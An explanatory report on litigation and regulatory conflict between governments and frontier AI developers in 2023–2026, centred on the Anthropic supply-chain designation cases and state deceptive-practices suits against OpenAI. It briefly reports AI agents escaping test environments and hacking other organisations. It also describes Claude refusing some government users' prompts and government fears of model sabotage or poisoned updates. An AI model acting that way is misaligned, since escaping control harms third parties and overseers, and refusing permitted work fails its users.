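# Litigation and regulatory conflict between governments and frontier AI developers

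## Who regulates frontier AI developers and how disputes reach court

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral and a few Chinese firms such as DeepSeek work at or near the same level. Since 2023, authorities in the United States and Europe have investigated, fined and sued these companies and, in one case, barred one from defence contracts. The companies have also sued governments, mostly over blacklisting and over laws that force them to publish information. The US federal government has begun to challenge state AI laws. Most of the important suits date from 2026, and most are still open.

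### Which companies count

Legislators wanted a test for "frontier" that a company could apply to itself, and they chose the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate fairly well. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power, so the law can apply to it before it has released anything. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, has heavier duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models.

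The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower than California's. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be in that class but is not a frontier model under California's law. California's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, whereas companies can contest the European presumption, and the Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class.

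Neither threshold measures danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Both laws allow for this. The Commission must amend its thresholds when technology makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

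The thresholds have limited bearing on the court cases, because laws against misleading consumers apply to any business and a government department can stop buying from any supplier. A suit over ChatGPT's safety claims, for example, would be much the same if the model had been trained with a hundredth of the computing power.

### Who moves first

A useful way to sort the disputes is by who has to open the proceeding.

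The plaintiff is often a government. In the US it is usually a state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who can investigate companies and sue them in the state's name. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight such suits, all filed on 14 October 2026, which accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The suits share lawyers and much of their text, but each state filed in its own courts. Counting Florida's suit from June, courts in nine states now have many of the same claims before them. California sued on 16 November on a different legal theory. Its attorney general calls OpenAI's way of developing models a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right held by the public at large, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).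 That suit arose from a loss-of-control incident in July, in which an OpenAI agent, without anyone directing it, left its test environment and hacked another AI company.

In other disputes the developer sues the government. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual usage restrictions that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product could endanger national security systems. Anthropic sued in March 2026. A few months earlier, xAI had sued California over a law on disclosing training data.

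The government also moved first in these cases, by blacklisting a company or passing a law, but it didn't need a judge's permission. When a department bars a supplier, the ban takes effect immediately. The supplier then has to sue, and it loses business in the meantime unless a judge suspends the ban. By contrast, an attorney general who wants OpenAI to change its testing must persuade a court, and OpenAI can carry on until then.

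In the remaining disputes, one government challenges another's AI law, and a developer is often among the challengers. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* describes the clearest example. In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado statute on AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions, and the US Justice Department then joined the case with its own complaint. The case does not fit this category neatly because it began as an ordinary suit by a company against a state, but the Justice Department's involvement also made it a contest over whether states may regulate AI in this way.

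### The public actors and their powers

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and much of the federal government's leverage over developers comes from its role as a customer. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A department can choose another vendor, which nobody disputed in that case. It can also set its own terms, as in January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A supply-chain risk designation goes further, because the company can also lose its work as a subcontractor to others.

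Other parts of the federal government have different powers. The Justice Department litigates, and a December 2025 executive order directed it to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and bring cases. The Commerce Department issues licences for exports of advanced AI chips. Because a company needs the licence before it can export, leaving an application unanswered has the same effect, for a while, as refusing it.

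State attorneys general can demand documents too, but they generally need a court order or a settlement to get money or a change in conduct. They can ask a judge for penalties, an order to stop a practice, or, as California has done, the profits the practice earned. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

In the EU, the main authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as graduated. The first is a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Under *Article 91* of the European Commission's text, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading reply. If the answers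 are not enough, *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model and the Commission to demand access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission require a company to fix a breach or reduce a risk and, as the strongest measure, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. California's penalty of $1 million per violation is much smaller, though the total would grow if a prosecutor could prove many violations.

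Two older kinds of regulator also have authority over chatbots. National data-protection authorities enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. They can order a company to stop processing people's data and fine it up to 4% of turnover. Online-safety regulators, such as Britain's Ofcom, oversee platforms and some chatbot services. In the EU, the Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and can fine them up to 6% of turnover. Christoph notes that privacy enforcement has suffered because it is divided among 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff, whereas the Commission directly enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office is also short of staff.

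### The stages of a US case

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what happened, which laws it believes the defendant broke and what it wants the court to do. The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff loses even if every fact in the complaint is true, because the law gives no remedy or the court has no power over the matter. If the judge disagrees, both sides normally exchange documents and question witnesses, which can take years.

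A plaintiff who cannot wait that long asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that preserves a party's position until the case is decided. The plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it will suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the public interest and the harm the order would cause the other side.

Summary judgment is a decision a judge can make without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. Either side can ask for it, and sometimes both do. The losing side can appeal, and the appeals court then reviews the existing record for legal errors without hearing new witnesses.

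Anthropic's suit in San Francisco went through most of this process unusually fast. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in an online archive of US court cases, gives the dates. Anthropic filed its complaint and asked for emergency relief on 9 March 2026, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* bound the agencies "pending final resolution of this action", so it was temporary and did not decide the case. Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek relief from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government appealed on 2 April, but the case in Lin's court continued. Both sides asked for summary judgment in June, and on 27 August, less than six months after the complaint, Lin ruled for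 Anthropic on most of its claims.

Cases brought by the attorneys general will follow the same broad pattern, but under each state's own rules and with appeals to that state's higher courts. One state's courts do not have to follow another's rulings, so judges in Kansas and Arizona could reach different conclusions.

### The petition for review

Under some statutes, a company challenges a federal agency's decision directly in an appeals court by filing a petition for review. The parties normally don't exchange evidence. The judges read the record the agency had when it decided, hear argument and rule. Instead of a preliminary injunction, the company can ask for a stay, which suspends the agency's decision while the court reviews it.

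Anthropic had to use both routes because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, one of which provides for a petition. It filed the petition with the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, also on 9 March. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused a stay on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly, and that it ruled for the government on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covered the decision as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. Within a month, two federal courts had reached opposite results on much the same events. They were applying different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit has no authority over trial courts in California, so neither ruling undid the other. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

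### Europe: the authority decides, then the courts review

An American attorney general who wants a penalty usually has to ask a judge for it, while the European Commission can impose one itself. Before the Commission fines a company under the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The case goes to court only if the company challenges the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a challenge carries some risk for the company. National data-protection authorities also make their decisions first, and the company can then appeal to a national court.

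A case may also end without going to court. If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

The first test of these powers was still at an early stage in early December 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other organisations during testing. Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission had so far sent only requests for information, but formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

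### Main disputes, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data; ChatGPT goes offline there for about four weeks |
| July 2023 | News emerges that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI |
| December 2024 | Italy's data-protection authority fines OpenAI €15 million |
| January 2025 | Italy's data-protection authority orders a block on DeepSeek's chatbot |
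| December 2025 | President Trump orders the creation of a Justice Department task force against state AI laws |
| December 2025 | xAI sues California over its law on disclosing training data |
| January 2026 | Ofcom and the European Commission open investigations of the platform X over images made with Grok |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk designation |
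| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March 2026 | The San Francisco court grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation |
| April 2026 | xAI sues Colorado over its AI law; the Justice Department joins the case |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| 27 August 2026 | The San Francisco court grants Anthropic summary judgment on most claims |
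| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit denies Anthropic's petition for review |
| October 2026 | The European Commission sends requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its petition |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sue OpenAI |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident |
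| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic |

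## Excluding a developer from government contracts

US agencies normally exclude a company from their contracts through suspension or debarment, which give the company notice and a chance to answer. In March 2026, after an American company had refused a contract term, the Department of War instead designated it under two statutes that Congress had passed to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live blog of a July court hearing.

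### From negotiation to ultimatum

The parties disputed few of the facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in its August order. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a person deciding. Both restrictions were in place when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it later gave Anthropic the $200 million agreement.

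In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them partly on technical grounds. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than the user intended, in ways that existing law did not foresee. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft language by email for three months. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

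On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and others from Anthropic. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about the model being unsafe or insecure. But he also said that the department had other vendors and that vendors would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act.

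The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept government orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. It is unclear whether the Act allows this. The power to make a factory deliver its usual product to the government first may not include the power to make a software company deliver on terms it has rejected, let alone retrain a model. The government never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide.

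The two threats are in tension, since one implies that the military needs Claude and the other that it can't safely use it. Lin took this as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. Both threats would make sense if the department objected only to the restrictions and wanted Claude either without them or not at all. But that explanation fits poorly with the department's later argument in court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its model, since a company forced to supply its product would surely pose a greater risk of tampering than a willing one.

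### The three government actions

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. In the same post, he barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence. Lin calls this a secondary boycott. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

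The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within hours or days. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

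The department wrote down its reasons only after the announcements. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto", that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had grown hostile in the press. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the September ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

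### Two statutes, two definitions

The department sent Anthropic a separate designation letter under each statute, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The two statutes define "supply chain risk" differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
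| Feared conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or "otherwise" subverting | Sabotaging, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise" manipulating |
| Feared result | Someone surveils, denies, disrupts or otherwise degrades the system's function | Someone surveils, denies, disrupts or otherwise manipulates the product's function |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information-technology products that agencies buy, and the data on them |
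| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance; Congress must receive an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |
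| Outcome for Anthropic | Unlawful (Lin, 27 August) | Lawful (2–1, 25 September) |

Section 3252 also bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority" if the department limits disclosure of its determination. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that those words may protect only the decision to withhold information, so the designation itself could still be challenged. In Anthropic's case, the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

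### Whether the risk requires a bad motive

Anthropic's main statutory argument under both laws was that Congress had saboteurs and hostile states in mind, not a company that openly states what it will not sell.

Lin agreed about section 3252. An adversary who sabotages or subverts a system acts covertly, but Anthropic had announced its terms and argued for them. Lin reasoned that the limits Congress put on the power would be meaningless if a vendor could become a potential adversary by insisting on a contract term.

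The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that conclusion but read the 2018 law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" in a dictionary sense, roughly to operate or control something with skill, and "deny" as declining to allow something. On these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny its function when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, because training controls how the product works and a refusal denies the user a function. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

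Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law therefore does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. (Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition.) *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the congressional record on the threats behind the law contradicts the majority's dictionary reading.

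The question is fairly close on the text alone. The word "otherwise" ties manipulation to the items before it, which supports Henderson's reading. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of those items and attached no motive to "extract data", which is some reason to think it added a motive where it wanted one. The bigger problem with the majority's reading is its breadth. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is manipulation, the definition barely limits the power to exclude, and companies are protected mainly by the required findings that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work.

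The two courts also enforced those findings very differently. Lin found that the department's record contained only boilerplate about less intrusive measures, with no sign that anyone had considered one. The letters to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other statute, accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude.

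### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

Part of the disagreement is about the technology. The two usage restrictions were contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Once the department or its main contractor installs a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Replacing it requires training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

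On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well switch Claude off before or during an operation. By 24 March he was writing only about the risk from model updates, and by the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin treated the shifting explanations as a sign of pretext.

Katsas considered the updates sufficient because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and will keep needing new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

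In its order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit told the parties to brief whether Anthropic can affect models it has already delivered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May argument, Katsas worried that the model would still be unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Those worries are reasonable, but they apply to any large language model. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason specific to Anthropic.

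### Retaliation for speech, or a response to a refused term

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech, even by taking away business to which the company had no right. To win a retaliation claim, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a seriously adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action.

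Both courts found the first part satisfied. In January Amodei had published a long essay on AI abuses, including autonomous weapons and surveillance in democracies. He gave an interview to the *New York Times* on 12 February, and the public refusal followed on 26 February. The government told Lin that the First Amendment does not protect statements connected with a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this because Anthropic was discussing a matter of public concern, namely how far the state should go in using a powerful technology. The D.C. Circuit likewise held that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety.

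There was also little doubt that the government's action was adverse. Before Lin, the government did not dispute that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and Katsas called the exclusion "plainly" adverse.

The courts disagreed on causation. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motivating factor, and so required the government to show that it would have done the same anyway. In his post, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic, although the restrictions had been in place for two years. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", which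 seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

Katsas read the same months as a failed negotiation. His argument, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, is based on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and through 2024 and 2025 the department responded by buying more from it. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. Hegseth's post was rude, but it was about the refusal. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had questioned the retaliation claim in March, before either court ruled on it.

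The strongest fact for Katsas's view is in Lin's order. Hegseth's ultimatum made the penalty depend on the contract term, so on its face Anthropic could have signed, kept criticising the department and avoided the designation. Lin answered that signing would not have helped, because the government said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. That inference seems weak, since the government took that position months later, in a court filing.

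Michael's memorandum is much stronger evidence for Anthropic. It was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, and it counted the company's conduct in the press as part of the danger. If the test is whether speech was a substantial factor, Anthropic very likely meets it. Under Katsas's wording, which requires that the speech caused the action, it is easier to conclude that the refusal was reason enough by itself.

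The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin's case included the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's secondary boycott, and a failed negotiation with the Pentagon does little to explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its own supply chain. A judge could consistently call the broad measures retaliation and the narrow one a contracting decision. But Lin held that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory too, and the government defended both designations largely with Michael's memorandum. The rulings do conflict on that point. Henderson would have decided the case on the statute alone and, as Reason notes, did not reach the speech claim.

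As a fallback, the government argued for the test courts use when it acts as an employer or a customer, which gives it more room to respond to speech and weighs its needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this test did not apply, because telling private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic goes well beyond managing a contract, and added that Anthropic would win under it anyway. When Lin asked at the July hearing whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

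### Notice and due process

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a person's or company's liberty or property. Nobody has a right to win a government contract, so Anthropic relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which required it to show damage to its reputation together with the loss of some legal right. Lin found both, because the government had officially labelled Anthropic a national security risk and the company had lost its right to be considered for federal work.

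A court then weighs the company's interest, the risk that the government has made a mistake and the burden of offering more procedure. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its terms, but the letter it received on 4 March excluded it immediately, before it had a chance to answer the charge that it was a security risk. In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

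Lin thought the risk of a mistake was high because the department had made one. The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained beforehand that it had no such access. A real emergency can justify acting first, for instance when a terrorist group might move its money before the government freezes it. Lin saw no such emergency here, since the department controls when it installs a new model.

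Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's decisions for the rule. The most recent, dated 18 August 2026, concerned Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing before applying such a label, unless the government shows a particular need for speed.

A month later the D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic on this issue as well. It accepted that the department had needed to move quickly and could give notice afterwards. It also held that any breach of section 4713's notice rule was harmless. The department had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as saying that by then Anthropic could "no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier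 hearing.

Whether a late hearing is as good as an early one depends on the alleged risk. If the department feared a remote off-switch, an early hearing might well have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could fully answer that concern. The D.C. Circuit relied on the refused term and the training of new versions, both of which Anthropic admitted, so a hearing had less to correct. Even so, an early hearing might have let Anthropic persuade the department to accept something milder than exclusion. Instead, Anthropic had to make that case in the spring to an official who had publicly declared the decision final on 27 February.

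### What follows for the military and its other vendors

The government's strongest argument does not depend on sabotage. A military that plans around an AI model needs to know that the model will do any lawful task in a crisis. Anthropic wanted to exclude two categories of use, and it trains each new version to its own principles. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an offer to grant exceptions by telephone would worry a commander. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the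 D.C. Circuit, where fifteen supported Anthropic.

Anthropic replied at the May argument that the department can simply stop buying Claude, which Lin's rulings always left it free to do. But defence contractors build Claude into products that they sell to the military, so the department could drop Anthropic as a supplier and still depend on its model. This is probably the best practical reason for some kind of exclusion. It didn't persuade Lin, because Michael never mentioned it in his memorandum and ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

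It also does not justify the secondary boycott, which covered business unrelated to the military. The government conceded before Lin that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's order, and did not try to defend it.

Critics of the D.C. Circuit ruling worry mostly about the next vendor. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice to accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat. CCIA similarly complains that the ruling treats an open licensing term as hostile conduct. CCIA is not neutral, since it joined TechNet (2026) and other trade associations in a brief for Anthropic, but the worry follows directly from the majority's reasoning. A vendor that raised its objections during negotiations would supply the evidence against itself, while one that secretly planned to limit its product could sign an "all lawful uses" clause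 without attracting attention.

A defender of the ruling could answer that Anthropic's case had unusual facts, including an argument over a live operation, and that the secretary still has to find an exclusion necessary. But that requirement won't reassure many contractors if courts defer to the secretary's finding as readily as this one did. The government's later behaviour also makes it look doubtful that excluding Anthropic was necessary. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing possible collaboration with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

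### The rulings in force and the appeals

Lin ruled partly in Anthropic's favor. The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. On the remaining claims, Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and the secondary boycott and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the measures. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that it had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without showing any harm.

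The section 4713 exclusion has stayed in force throughout, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), came from the same three judges who decided the case in September.

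The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final ruling has since superseded that injunction, so winning the appeal would not by itself restore the designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the three D.C. Circuit judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and excused the failure to give the notice Congress required. It also says the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports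 that the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the full court to take the case.

The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court grants the petition, it would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it.

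## Suits over deceptive safety claims

Unlike the Pentagon, state attorneys general need a judge's order. Most of those who have sued OpenAI rely on deceptive-practices laws, which are state consumer-protection statutes that forbid misleading claims in trade and let the attorney general seek penalties. Florida sued OpenAI under one in June 2026, eight more states did so on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October. These cases are at an early stage, so most of the states' claims about ChatGPT are still allegations.

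### What a state has to prove

Most of these statutes borrow from the federal ban on deceptive practices, and under Florida's, judges must give great weight to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) interpretation of that ban. The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement.

The state must first identify a representation. An advertisement, a blog post or an age rating in an app store counts, and silence about a known danger can count too. Florida goes further and treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language as a false claim that it has human characteristics.

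The representation must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Judges consider the overall impression, so a literally true advertisement can still deceive. If a company aims a claim at parents, judges ask how a reasonable parent would understand it. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim when it makes the claim. This helps a state because it can challenge a safety claim by showing that OpenAI lacked evidence for it, without having to measure how dangerous ChatGPT is.

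The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. Materiality is seldom hard to show for a claim about children's safety. Florida's courts phrase this element differently, asking whether the deception works to the consumer's detriment.

An attorney general usually does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person relied on the claim. Florida can collect penalties only for wilful violations, but its statute counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Texas reads its law very broadly. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) reports that the state claims the power to pursue a deceptive statement even if it never reached a consumer, and that an old or obscure statement can be enough. The article was written for a law firm's business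 readers and describes the state's position, which a court might not accept in full.

The same statutes usually also forbid unfair practices. To prove unfairness, the state does have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. Florida brings both kinds of claim, and which defences can help OpenAI depends on the claim.

### Why attorneys general start with these laws

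Every state already has such a statute, so an attorney general can sue without waiting for new legislation, even over statements a company made years ago. AI-specific laws tend to be much narrower. California's SB 53, for instance, covers severe risks from the largest models and would be little help to a parent whose child had received dangerous medical advice.

In February 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis that named consumer-protection and children's privacy statutes as the main tools for AI products (The Innovation Attorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, 2026). Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets users talk to invented personalities. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June, a coalition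 of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

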